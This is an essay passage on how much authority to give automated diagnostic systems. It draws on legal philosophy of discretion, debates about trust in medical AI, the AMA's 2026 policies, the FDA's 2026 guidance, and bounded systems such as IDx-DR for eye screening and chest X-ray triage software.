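# Delegating diagnosis to automated medical systems: how much authority, and within what limits

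## What it means to delegate a diagnosis

Diagnosis means finding out which illness, if any, explains a person's symptoms. For most of the history of medicine, people did all of this work themselves, using measurements from instruments. Software can now do part of it, such as reading scans or asking patients how they feel, so patients, clinicians and regulators have to choose how much of the decision to hand over. A mandate is the authority they give a system to decide something, including any limits on that authority.

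A man of fifty has coughed for three weeks, and a clinic X-rays his chest. The clinic could then give an automated system one of two instructions. "Report whether this X-ray is normal" specifies the question, the thing to examine and the two possible answers. "Find out what is wrong and deal with it" leaves the system to decide which causes to consider, which tests to order, when to stop testing and what to do about the result, including whether to wait a fortnight and see. The cough could come from tuberculosis, asthma, acid reflux, heart failure, a tumour or a pill he takes for his blood pressure. Several of these don't show on an X-ray, so he could go home with a correct result of "normal" and no explanation for his cough.

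### What a diagnosis decides

A diagnosis can be a label, such as "tuberculosis". It can be a probability, which is often all the evidence supports. Or it can be a next step, such as a sputum test, a course of antibiotics or a bed in an isolation ward. Settling one of these does not necessarily settle the others. A doctor who puts the chance of tuberculosis at 10% may send off a sputum sample without using the label, and two doctors who agree on the 10% may disagree about whether to isolate the patient in the meantime. A machine can be given authority over the label without authority over the next step, but in practice it often gets both, because many clinics have a standing rule about what happens to anyone with a suspicious chest X-ray.

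Two figures describe how well a test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a cough have X-rays, and 50 of them have tuberculosis. A machine flags some of the X-rays and clears the rest.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has tuberculosis | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not have tuberculosis | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

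Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 760 out of 950, or 80%. Neither figure is the probability that a flagged patient is ill, which is what he would want to know. That probability comes from reading down the column instead of across the row. There are 235 people with flagged films, and 45 of them, about 19%, have tuberculosis.

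Most such machines compute a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the estimated probability of disease above which the system acts. With a lower threshold, the same machine might catch 48 of the 50 cases instead of 45, but flag 380 people without tuberculosis instead of 190. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a case and how bad it is to alarm a healthy person. Neither an X-ray nor the usual summaries of accuracy contain that information. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, cite an early validation in Tanzania of CAD4TB, a program that reads chest films for tuberculosis, which found an "area under the curve" of 0.84. This means that, given one patient with the disease and one without, the program would score the sick one higher about 84% of the time. That figure summarises performance across all possible thresholds,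 so it doesn't show which one to use. Even the narrow instruction therefore depends on a judgement about harms that someone makes before the first patient arrives.

### Rules, and what they leave open

A procedure-bound mandate fixes the question, the patients, the method and the permitted outputs in advance. An open-ended mandate sets a goal, such as finding and treating the illness, and leaves the method and other decisions to the system. The two differ in how much discretion they give the system, meaning authority to decide questions that rules written in advance do not settle.

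That definition comes from the philosophy of law, where the problem is how much a legislature may leave to judges and officials. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, gave a talk on this problem at Harvard in 1956, which the *Harvard Law Review* printed as *Discretion* (2013). He began with five questions, from what discretion is to how to get the most good and the least harm out of it. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* traces Hart's answers through domestic examples. A guest who picks a martini over a sherry because he likes martinis exercises no discretion, since he appeals to no principle that anyone could criticise. Neither does someone who takes the knife from a drawer of cutlery to sharpen a pencil, since no other choice makes sense.

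Hart's central case is a young hostess deciding whether to lay her best silver knives. The knives are beautiful but heavy, blunt and a little showy, and one of the guests is an old judge with shaky hands. Her aim, a successful dinner, is vague. She cannot be sure how either choice will turn out, and she has no rule for weighing the beauty of the table against the comfort of the guests. Her decision is better described as "wise" than as "right". If someone challenges it, she can defend it by explaining what she weighed and whom she asked, or by pointing to how the evening went. Hart thought that a carefully reasoned decision stays justified even when the evening goes badly.

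A doctor who must "find out what is wrong and deal with it" has to use judgment. Reading an X-ray with a neural network is closer to applying a fixed rule, although engineers fit the network to examples rather than writing its rules. Once they have locked the network and set the threshold, it gives the same answer for the same film, and a sputum culture can show whether that answer is correct. The doctor must also make decisions that a culture can't check, such as whether to start a frail man on months of antibiotics because of a doubtful shadow.

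Hart argued that lawmakers cannot write a rule for every case "because we are men, not gods". Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* sets this passage beside the Harvard talk. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly keeps out buses, but a child's electric car raises a question the rule's makers never considered, which is how much quiet to give up for how much fun. Medicine has many such cases. A protocol for chest films, for example, may not cover a patient with one lung. On Hart's view, legal systems compromise by using firm rules where people need to know where they stand without asking an official, and loose standards such as "due care" where the decision has to wait for the particular case.

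Hart's distinction between open and concealed discretion also applies well to diagnosis. Lawmakers sometimes grant discretion openly, as when they tell a commission to set a "fair" railway rate. At other times they write rules meant to settle everything, but a case arises that the rules don't cover, and an official has to decide it anyway. An open-ended mandate gives a machine open discretion, while a procedure-bound mandate can give it concealed discretion by accident. If the machine receives the film of the one-lunged patient and returns "abnormal" as it would for anyone else, it has settled a question that nobody considered or meant to give it. Narrow wording alone does not prevent this, so somebody has to write down the cases in which the machine must stop.

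In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford and best-known critic, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as the space left open by the surrounding ring. The image is a useful reminder that people have discretion only within some set of rules. Dworkin, however, meant it as a caricature of the view he opposed. He thought that principles and policies still bear on a judge when the rules don't settle a case. Similarly, a doctor whose guidelines don't settle a case still has to consider what the patient wants, what he can bear and what she owes to the people he might infect. Anyone who delegates her discretion to a machine also delegates the handling of those considerations.

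### Trust as a grant of discretion

The philosopher Philip Nickel applied Hart's idea to medical AI in 2022. He argues that a clinician trusts a system when two kinds of expectation dispose her to give it discretionary authority over questions that matter in practice. She predicts that it will perform well, and she has a view of what it ought to do given its purpose, as the buyer of a smoke alarm thinks it ought to go off in a fire. A clinic that hands its films to software only because it cannot find a radiologist has granted authority, but not because of these expectations, so Nickel would not call that trust.

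Nickel's main example is a doctor who used to decide from her own experience whether a fragile patient should have a certain intervention, and who now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score adopted by her hospital. Discretion has moved from her to the score, and Nickel thinks that a duty to answer the question well, and without sacrificing such things as fairness or the patient's well-being, moves with it. Because software cannot owe anyone anything, he calls it the object of the obligation but not its bearer, and puts the burden on the people who design and deploy it.

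Nickel's reason is that the system's makers invited clinicians to rely on it. They offered the product for a purpose and built a display that presents a risk as a fact, knowing that clinicians would act on it. A simpler account, which Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed in 2020, treats trust as little more than a disposition to stop checking. On that view, a clinician whose trust turns out badly has only herself to blame. Nickel also addresses the worry that clinicians never meet the engineers. He compares them to someone quarantined at home, who can trust whoever delivers parcels to the building without knowing whether it is one person or several.

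He then gives four questions for judging whether such trust is sound:

1. Over what question does the clinician hand over authority?
2. Are there good reasons for handing it over?
3. Does the clinician have access to those reasons?
4. Does the authority stay within proper bounds?

A clinician's good reasons for relying on X-ray software might be that it makes fewer mistakes than she does, or that it costs less and treats like cases alike across a ward. She might learn of these reasons from training, from the hospital's technology staff or from using the product. Nickel warns against confusing them with the explanations that some systems attach to individual outputs. A coloured patch showing which part of a film raised the score is not evidence that the scores are reliable. The clinician also lacks proper access to the reasons if the software has a second use that nobody mentioned, such as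 letting managers compare doctors. Nickel lists several ways in which the limits on delegation can fail: tools come to be used for purposes they were not built for, clinicians lose skills they no longer practise, and automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should make them doubt it.

The open-ended instruction "find out what is wrong" is a problem because it mostly gives the system permission to choose the questions. We can infer little about how well a system diagnoses reflux from evidence that it is good at diagnosing tuberculosis. Nickel allows that clinicians might one day transfer most of what they do, task by task, if the four answers were satisfactory for each task. But that condition is hard to meet when the instruction doesn't specify the tasks.

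### Trust or mere reliance

Nickel was writing against critics who thought that the word "trust" should not be applied to machines. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, compares two people. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday and plans his break-in around it. Brendan, when the pain of his chronic illness gets worse, goes to the GP who has managed it for fifteen years. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. The philosophers Hatherley draws on attribute the difference to the other person's goodwill, or to an obligation that she takes on. A machine has no goodwill because it has no motives. And if it misses a fatal illness, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be odd to blame the software. Hatherley concludes that a patient can rely on such a system, as he relies on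 the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) also concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Some theories treat trust as a prediction from past performance. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. Other theories require the trusted party to have goodwill or to be able to bear responsibility, and Ryan argues that AI can do neither. Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by how people feel when things go wrong. They may be disappointed by a broken lift or a dog that has torn up the couch, but they feel betrayed only by other people. Ryan draws this distinction partly out of concern that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility.

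Not everyone accepts this. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that medical AI can be trusted on at least one philosophical account of trust, and *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (2024) describes the dispute as still fierce. The dispute matters less than its intensity suggests, because both sides want the makers to be accountable. Ryan accepts that people can trust developers and the firms they work for. Nickel, in a version of his theory sketched to meet this objection, says that trusting the software ultimately means trusting those same people through their product. On either view, software can have authority to settle a question but cannot answer for settling it badly, so a mandate needs a person or an institution to take responsibility. Hatherley's other worry remains. If doctors come to defer to better machines, Brendan may get a more accurate diagnosis but lose the person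 he trusted.

### How much autonomy, and who grants it

Brown and Yamoah describe a range of systems. At one end is a reference database, which returns information when a clinician asks for it. In the middle is decision support, where software offers a finding and a clinician interprets it. At the other end, the system's output is final, and people may act on it without review because the clinic is busy or short of staff. A diagnostic system is autonomous if people act on its output without a clinician first reviewing the case. Brown and Yamoah's definition is similar: the system analyses a particular patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, and its output is meant to be acted on, with no mandatory review first.

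Other writers number the steps, but their numbers do not match. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has levels 0 to 5, and at level 2 a human confirms what the AI does. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), level 2 means advice tailored to a patient. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels. Its level 2 systems break a task into parts and call on other tools, while a clinician can still override them. The paper finds no current system fully at level 3. Brown and Yamoah consider only whether a human reviews a system's output before it leads to action, and they find autonomous systems already in use in several African countries.

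These numbers don't measure how wide the question is, and they don't follow from how capable the system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can keep the same model and change only what its user has to do. A hospital could ask a powerful general model a wide question but give it almost no autonomy, by handing it the coughing man's entire record, asking what is wrong, and having a physician approve every word. The tuberculosis software in Tanzania answers a narrow question with nearly complete autonomy. Its makers designed it for places with no trained reader on site, and Brown and Yamoah report that a patient there may get a classification before any clinician has looked at the film.

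It also matters whether a patient, a clinician or a regulator does the delegating. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana, run by mobile phone operators and digital health companies, that collect symptoms and return advice or a referral. A woman who relies on such an answer to decide whether to travel to a clinic has delegated the decision herself, perhaps without realising that software made it, and she can do so only for her own case. A clinician delegates questions that her licence entitles her to decide, for the patients in her care. A regulator, which makes no diagnoses itself, allows a class of systems onto the market for a stated purpose, and so acts for thousands of people it will never meet, much as Hart's lawmaker does. The three do not always act together. No clinician takes part in the Ghanaian exchange, and Brown and Yamoah report that, as of 2024, seven African countries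 had drafted national AI strategies but none had brought formal AI regulation into force. Even where a regulator has approved a system, a doctor may decline to use it and a patient may ask for a doctor.

### The five limits of a mandate

A mandate can have five kinds of limits, no matter who grants it. The table shows how they apply to the man with the cough. The middle column shows only one way to fill in the details of the narrow instruction, while the right-hand column uses the wide instruction as given.

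| Limit | "Report whether this X-ray is normal" | "Find out what is wrong and deal with it" |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Is this film normal? | Whatever may be causing the cough |
| The patients | Adults with a cough at one screening clinic | Anyone who asks |
| The permitted actions | Return "normal", "abnormal" or "cannot tell" | Test, treat, refer or wait |
| The human review | A clinician reads every abnormal film the same day | None stated |
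| The duration, with grounds for withdrawal | One year, or until missed cases pass a set rate | None stated |

The limits are independent of one another. A hospital could let a system consider any cause of a cough but only make recommendations, and only for twenty named patients over one month.

It matters which patients the machine is allowed to diagnose, because a flagged patient's chance of being ill depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If the machine from the earlier example were used, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a town where 10 people in 1,000 have tuberculosis instead of 50, it would flag 9 people who have the disease and 198 who do not. A flagged patient's chance of being ill would drop from 19% to about 4%. Sending every flagged patient straight to treatment would be reckless in this town, though it might be defensible in a population where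 tuberculosis was very common.

The permitted actions determine which parts of a diagnosis the system decides. Calling an X-ray abnormal, ordering a sputum test and starting drug treatment are separate grants of authority, and a mandate can stop after any of them. It can also let the system abstain when its confidence is too low, which leaves the system with less discretion than one that must decide every case.

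Human review varies mainly in its timing. In sign-off, a clinician reviews and approves an output before it affects the patient. Retrospective review comes after outputs have taken effect, and may cover all of them or a sample. It is too late to help a patient already sent home with tuberculosis, but it can reveal that the clinic has been sending too many such patients home. In escalation, the system hands a case to a clinician. A hard stop is a written condition, such as the patient having one lung or blood in the sputum, that forces the system to stop and escalate. Hard stops are the main defence against the concealed discretion that Hart described, but they work only for unexpected cases that someone thought to list.

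The last limit on a mandate is how long it lasts. It may run until a set date or for a set number of cases, and it may list events that would end it sooner, such as a run of missed cancers, an untested software update, or a fall in concordance (the share of cases in which the system and the reviewing clinicians reach the same decision). Without such terms, the mandate continues until someone notices a problem and has the power to act on it. Patients are badly placed to do either, because each sees only one case and can withdraw the system's authority only over their own care.

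## The view that a physician should make every diagnosis

The strictest limit on an automated system's authority is to reserve the diagnosis for a physician. The system may read a coughing patient's X-ray, rank the possible causes and draft a plan, but a physician must approve all of this before it reaches the patient. Much of organised medicine in the United States holds some version of this view, and the federal rules on medical software rely on it.

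The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, held this view about other professions before applying it to machines. One of its standing policies, aimed at laboratory scientists with PhDs, reserves diagnosis for licensed physicians and people they supervise. *Reference Committee B* (2026), a handbook for the AMA's June 2026 annual meeting, lists that policy among those to keep, alongside one against independent practice by nurses. A sceptic could fairly see the campaign against autonomous AI as the latest attempt to protect physicians from competition. Self-interest might explain why physicians make the arguments, but the arguments could still be good.

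### What the AMA asked for in 2026

The Texas delegation's Resolution 238 would have had the AMA lobby for laws prohibiting AI "as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool" or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and care management and to keep the Federation of State Medical Boards from opening the way to licences for AI "providers".

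Delegates passed neither text. According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), the committee that heard the testimony recommended a replacement because the subject was complex and still changing. The replacement would set some policy at once and leave the rest for AMA staff to study.

The House of Delegates adopted the softer version on 9 June 2026. It directs the AMA to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including diagnostic ones, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). These tools would have to work within a physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician", respect the continuity of care, have auditable data on safety and efficacy, and comply with rules on liability and documentation. Delegates also told the AMA to study how regulators might license these systems, although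 Tyroch had hoped to rule out licensing.

"At the direction of" is a loose phrase. A physician could direct software to read every film at her clinic and send home anyone whose film is normal, without seeing a single case herself. An AMA press release describes the new policies more strictly, calling AI "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Older AMA policy falls somewhere between. "With few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to override the machine in medical decisions, and should step in earlier as the possible harm grows. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Yet the AMA also expects the developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and to insure against it, which suggests that it accepts some use of these systems. It seems to want physicians to sign off on diagnoses as a rule,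 with exceptions that it has not listed.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly argued in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them. The American Academy of Family Physicians would have preferred further study to an AMA resolution, according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a MedPage Today report copied on the Awesome Capital blog. The academy's speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, still called AI support for clinical decisions inadvisable for now unless a physician verifies it.

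### Why it should be a physician

Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, told the delegates about a program that misread a patient's laboratory results. The program reported an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over about three months, and a result of 6.5% or higher suggests diabetes. But 11.2 was the patient's haemoglobin, a different measurement, and that value suggests mild anaemia at most. Patel had heard the story from another delegate. It proves less than she wanted, since a better program would have caught the mistake by checking the units.

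A stronger example for this view is one in which all the data are correct. Seliby Perkins said that refills for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes "are not merely administrative transactions". Some common blood pressure pills cause a dry cough. If a man with this cough requests a refill from software that checks only his dose and blood pressure, it may renew the pill that is causing the cough. A doctor in the room would hear him cough, even if nobody had thought beforehand to ask about it.

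An alternative is to let the machine handle ordinary cases and call a doctor for unusual ones. Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that this works only if the machine can detect that a case is unusual. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble when a pupil turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at recognising its own limits than at passing medical exams.

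The argument from the bedside works well for broad questions, but it has little bearing on whether a given film is normal. It also doesn't show that the observant person must be a physician, since a nurse would hear the cough too.

The case for a licence rests on accountability. A doctor who misdiagnoses through carelessness can lose the right to practise, and a board of her peers can make her explain herself. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend a pilot in which software renews prescriptions. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care, but the state declined, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Without a licensed person to hold to account, everyone involved can blame someone else. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in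 *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, describe developers who call their product just a tool and hospitals that point to the vendor's marketing.

The AMA's own policy on liability weakens this argument. It holds that physicians who have no reason to doubt an AI product should not be liable for its performance. A physician would remain answerable for her own judgement, but if she relied in good faith on a wrong output, the patient may find that her signature guarantees less than he thought. Her signature is also worth little if she has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree with the machine, and she then takes the blame for decisions she didn't really make.

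### Does medicine need to know why?

Both of those arguments would weaken if software became more observant and its makers more answerable. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, make an argument that greater accuracy could not defeat. An epistemic authority is someone who has standing to tell others what to believe because she is better placed to know. They adopt the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's idea that a doctor's authority comes from the practice she has learned, not from the true beliefs she holds. She knows what counts as a good reason, how strong the evidence is and how to investigate a question, and she uses this knowledge to help the patient form his own view.

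Medical scientists form hypotheses, test them and look for causes. Machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data without needing a theory of what produced them. A model also cannot check its outputs against anything outside its data. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that as long as medicine aims to explain facts as well as establish them, AI should be one of the doctor's tools, like the stethoscope.

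Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. Software trained on the hospital's films might learn to associate the look of a portable film with tuberculosis. It would then do well at that hospital but badly at a clinic where everyone stands for an X-ray. A radiologist knows what tuberculosis does to a lung and would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

But much of medicine would fail the same test. The philosopher Alex John London thinks that being able to explain a result matters less than being able to produce it. His example is lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe to steady a patient's mood without knowing exactly how it works. There are many others. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, nearly two centuries before anyone identified vitamin C. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics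 produce unconsciousness. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical researchers treat these gaps as work still to do, and run randomised trials to establish causes. They argue that someone who accepts a treatment merely because it works has a practical reason to do so, but not a reason that bears on what is true.

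This reply confuses two meanings of "why". Researchers who give half of a group lithium and the other half a placebo can learn that lithium causes the improvement without learning how. Evidence-based medicine, which Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe as the main practice of western medicine today, ranks trials as the strongest evidence and reasoning from mechanisms as the weakest. If a trial is enough to justify prescribing lithium, it is hard to see why a trial could not justify relying on diagnostic software. Researchers could assign some clinics to use the software and others to continue without it, then count the missed cases and the deaths. If the clinics were varied enough, the researchers would probably discover the problem with portable films.

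Their argument gives a doctor good reason not to defer to a machine every time its conclusion differs from hers. But a machine can have permission to settle one question without having authority over what she should believe, as a laboratory analyser does when it counts blood cells. The argument has more force against the instruction to "find out what is wrong and deal with it". Popowicz's doctor has to work out what is right for a particular patient, given his circumstances and what he cares about, which a trial can't establish.

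### How US law relies on the physician

The physician's role is one reason US law exempts some software from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports a health professional's decisions, provided that it does not analyse images or signals and that the professional can review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

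Under the device rules, a program that answers a wider question can, oddly, get less scrutiny. A program that answers one question about the coughing man's X-ray falls under the rules because it analyses an image. A program that reads his written record and gives his doctor a ranked list of everything that might be wrong with him may be exempt, on the theory that the doctor will check the list.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that exempts more software from review as a medical device. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment as a device. Ranji explains in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that software may now give a single answer and still be exempt if there is "only one clinically appropriate recommendation". The FDA also requires developers to disclose less about how their software reaches its recommendations,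 and lets exempt software draw on some clinical summaries, such as hospital discharge notes. Software for time-critical decisions is still a device. But the FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that recommend antibiotics for an infection or intravenous fluids for an electrolyte imbalance, and Ranji notes that both can be urgent.

To apply the rule on single recommendations, someone must first judge whether only one answer is appropriate. There is rarely only one when a man arrives with a cough, though there may be once his sputum has grown tuberculosis. If the software makes that judgement, it has already done much of the diagnosing, and the physician has no alternatives to compare its answer with.

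Goodman and Morgan warn that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, though the earlier policy would probably have required it. They want trials of how software should pass information to doctors, including whether it should list every possible diagnosis or only the few most likely. A list that is too short may leave out the real illness, while one that is too long may lead to needless tests. Ranji shares Nickel's worries about automation bias and lost skills.

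A physician's involvement can therefore end up replacing testing of the software, when patients might reasonably expect both. In its 2026 policy, the AMA calls for auditable evidence as well as a treating physician's direction.

### What hospitals let the machines do

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install or use health-care AI. They asked about "agentic" systems, which vendors promote as able to plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but found "tightly bounded assistance". One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". The successful ones wrote up consultations or handled billing and insurance approvals. Another system helped to program deep brain stimulators and cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they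 took effect.

Participants considered autonomous diagnosis out of reach, and one doubted anybody would ever want it. Some of their reasons were technical. A professor of medicine described asking which clinical trials a patient could join and getting four one time and none another. Other reasons concerned blame. A surgeon may distrust a tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for what happens. The researchers think liability and accountability explain the limits as much as the technology does.

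The study is better evidence of what American insiders believed in late 2025 than of what was happening. Some participants were referred by others, and only two are listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The paper states that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings, but the tuberculosis software in Tanzania was already an exception, and the FDA had authorised an autonomous eye-screening system in 2018. Utah's prescribing pilot began the month after the interviews ended.

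### Patients with no physician

All of this assumes that a physician is available. Goodman and Morgan, who want more safety research on these tools, describe patient access to care in the United States as "abysmal". The Tanzanian software exists because many clinics have no trained reader. Where such shortages exist, requiring a physician for every diagnosis can leave patients undiagnosed or delay their diagnosis by weeks, during which a person with tuberculosis can keep infecting their family.

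Under the AMA's definition, a person is qualified to oversee diagnostic software only if they could do the same work without it. A rural doctor who buys X-ray software because she reads films poorly would not qualify. The places that most need the software would therefore have the hardest time meeting the conditions for using it.

Supporters of this view have considered patients in poor and underserved areas. Leanna Knight, a resident physician from Rhode Island, warned the AMA's delegates that companies and health systems might concentrate AI in poor communities, where patients would get "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation". The Texas delegation began its resolution by crediting AI with expanding access to care in rural and underserved areas, but asked only for the ban. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* quotes Philip Bernard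 of the Texas Medical Association, who expects that replacing physicians' decisions with AI would eventually break down the patient-physician relationship. Knight accepted that AI may one day be more efficient than doctors, but was unwilling to give up "the humanity of being someone's doctor" for that efficiency.

Knight's warning is persuasive wherever more money or effort could bring in a physician. A government that can send software to a poor district for a fraction of a doctor's salary has less reason to pay a doctor to go there, and a stopgap could become permanent. The warning is less persuasive for a patient who must choose this month between software and nobody, and who has no relationship with a physician to lose. To make their case for that patient, Knight and Bernard would have to show that keeping the software out brings a doctor sooner, and neither offered evidence that it would.

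## The view that a machine may decide alone within one specified task

A patient who can't see a physician this month may not have to go without a diagnosis. Her clinic could let software settle one question about her, using a method fixed beforehand, and leave everything else to whatever staff it has. People who favour this arrangement can accept most of what the AMA's delegates said about bedside care, but they think some questions don't require such care.

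Supporters of this view mainly argue that when a mandate fixes the question, the patients, the method and the outputs, researchers can run a trial on the same terms and so test the exact authority the clinic is about to grant. For example, if software is to report whether adults with diabetes have a certain eye disease, using photographs from one model of camera, researchers can recruit such adults, take such photographs and compare the software's answers with those of experts. A mandate to "find out what is wrong and deal with it" gives them nothing so definite to test, because the question changes from patient to patient.

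Three systems operate under such mandates. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines eyes. Oxipit's ChestLink reports on chest X-rays, and Skin Analytics' DERM assesses marks and growths on the skin.

| Limit | IDx-DR | ChestLink | DERM in the English NHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Does this patient have more than mild diabetic eye disease? | Is this film free of abnormalities? | Which of seven categories does this lesion belong to? |
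| The patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease | People having a chest X-ray | Adults urgently referred for suspected skin cancer |
| The permitted actions | Report "detected", "not detected" or no result | Report a film as normal, or pass it on | Discharge from the urgent pathway, or pass to a dermatologist |
| The human review | An eye specialist examines patients with a positive result | A radiologist reads every film that the software doesn't clear | A dermatologist reviews suspected cancer and pre-cancer, and a clinician reviews all results for black or brown skin |
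| The duration, with grounds for withdrawal | No end date, but major changes need a new FDA filing | As long as its European certificate is valid | Three years from May 2025, if the company keeps collecting evidence |

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system, to check for the disease in primary care without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

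The evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 adults at ten American primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye for the software. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the same patients. Experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and prevented the company from accessing the results.

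The researchers had both a software result and a grade from the readers for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA. Of the 581 patients it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had more than mild disease, but none of those 25 was among the 16 patients with the most advanced form.

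A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novices taking the pictures and partly to a stricter standard, since the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of each retina as the software did. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease, but in ordinary use it missed about 13. Ophthalmologists who examine the retina directly may still miss more. In earlier studies, they found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, though in different patients.

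The trial excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). It also excluded anyone who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, or an earlier diagnosis of certain serious retinal diseases. These people already have a reason to see an eye specialist. Everyone in the trial had come for a check without reporting symptoms, so the trial tested the software for screening. It provides little evidence of how the software would perform on patients who seek care because their sight is failing.

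Other companies have followed the same route. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA authorisations in this class, the latest for iPredict-DR in July 2026. The *IDx-DR* record in AccessGUDID, the government's device database, shows that version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, is still on the market. A rival, AEYE-DS, works with a handheld camera. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that AEYE-DS has a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a specificity of 89% to 94%, and gives a result for more than 99% of patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) presents three prospective studies of AEYE-DS covering more than 1,200 patients.

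These trials measure whether the software agrees with experts, not whether patients keep their sight. Correctly flagging disease doesn't help a patient who never sees the specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a study in which people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up.

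### Abstention and the normal chest X-ray

IDx-DR gives an answer for nearly every patient whose photographs are clear enough. Software for chest X-rays can have a much narrower job, which is to pick out films that are almost certainly normal and abstain on all the others. It works in four steps:

1. The software estimates the probability that the film shows an abnormality.
2. It compares this estimate with a limit that someone set in advance, such as 2%.
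3. If the estimate is below the limit, the software reports the film as normal, and no radiologist reads it.
4. If the estimate is at or above the limit, the software abstains, and the film joins the radiologists' queue.

Where the limit should sit depends on how one weighs a missed illness against a radiologist's time.

Many programs give scores instead of true probabilities, so their users have to adapt the first step. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* uses a program that looks for ten abnormalities, such as fluid around the lung, and scores each from 0 to 100. The program has no score for "normal", so the paper calculates one by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. A film whose highest score was 4 would have a normality of 96. The paper counts a film as normal only if this figure is above a set threshold.

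In an invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are abnormal.

| | Cleared as normal | Passed to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Normal | 112 | 288 | 400 |
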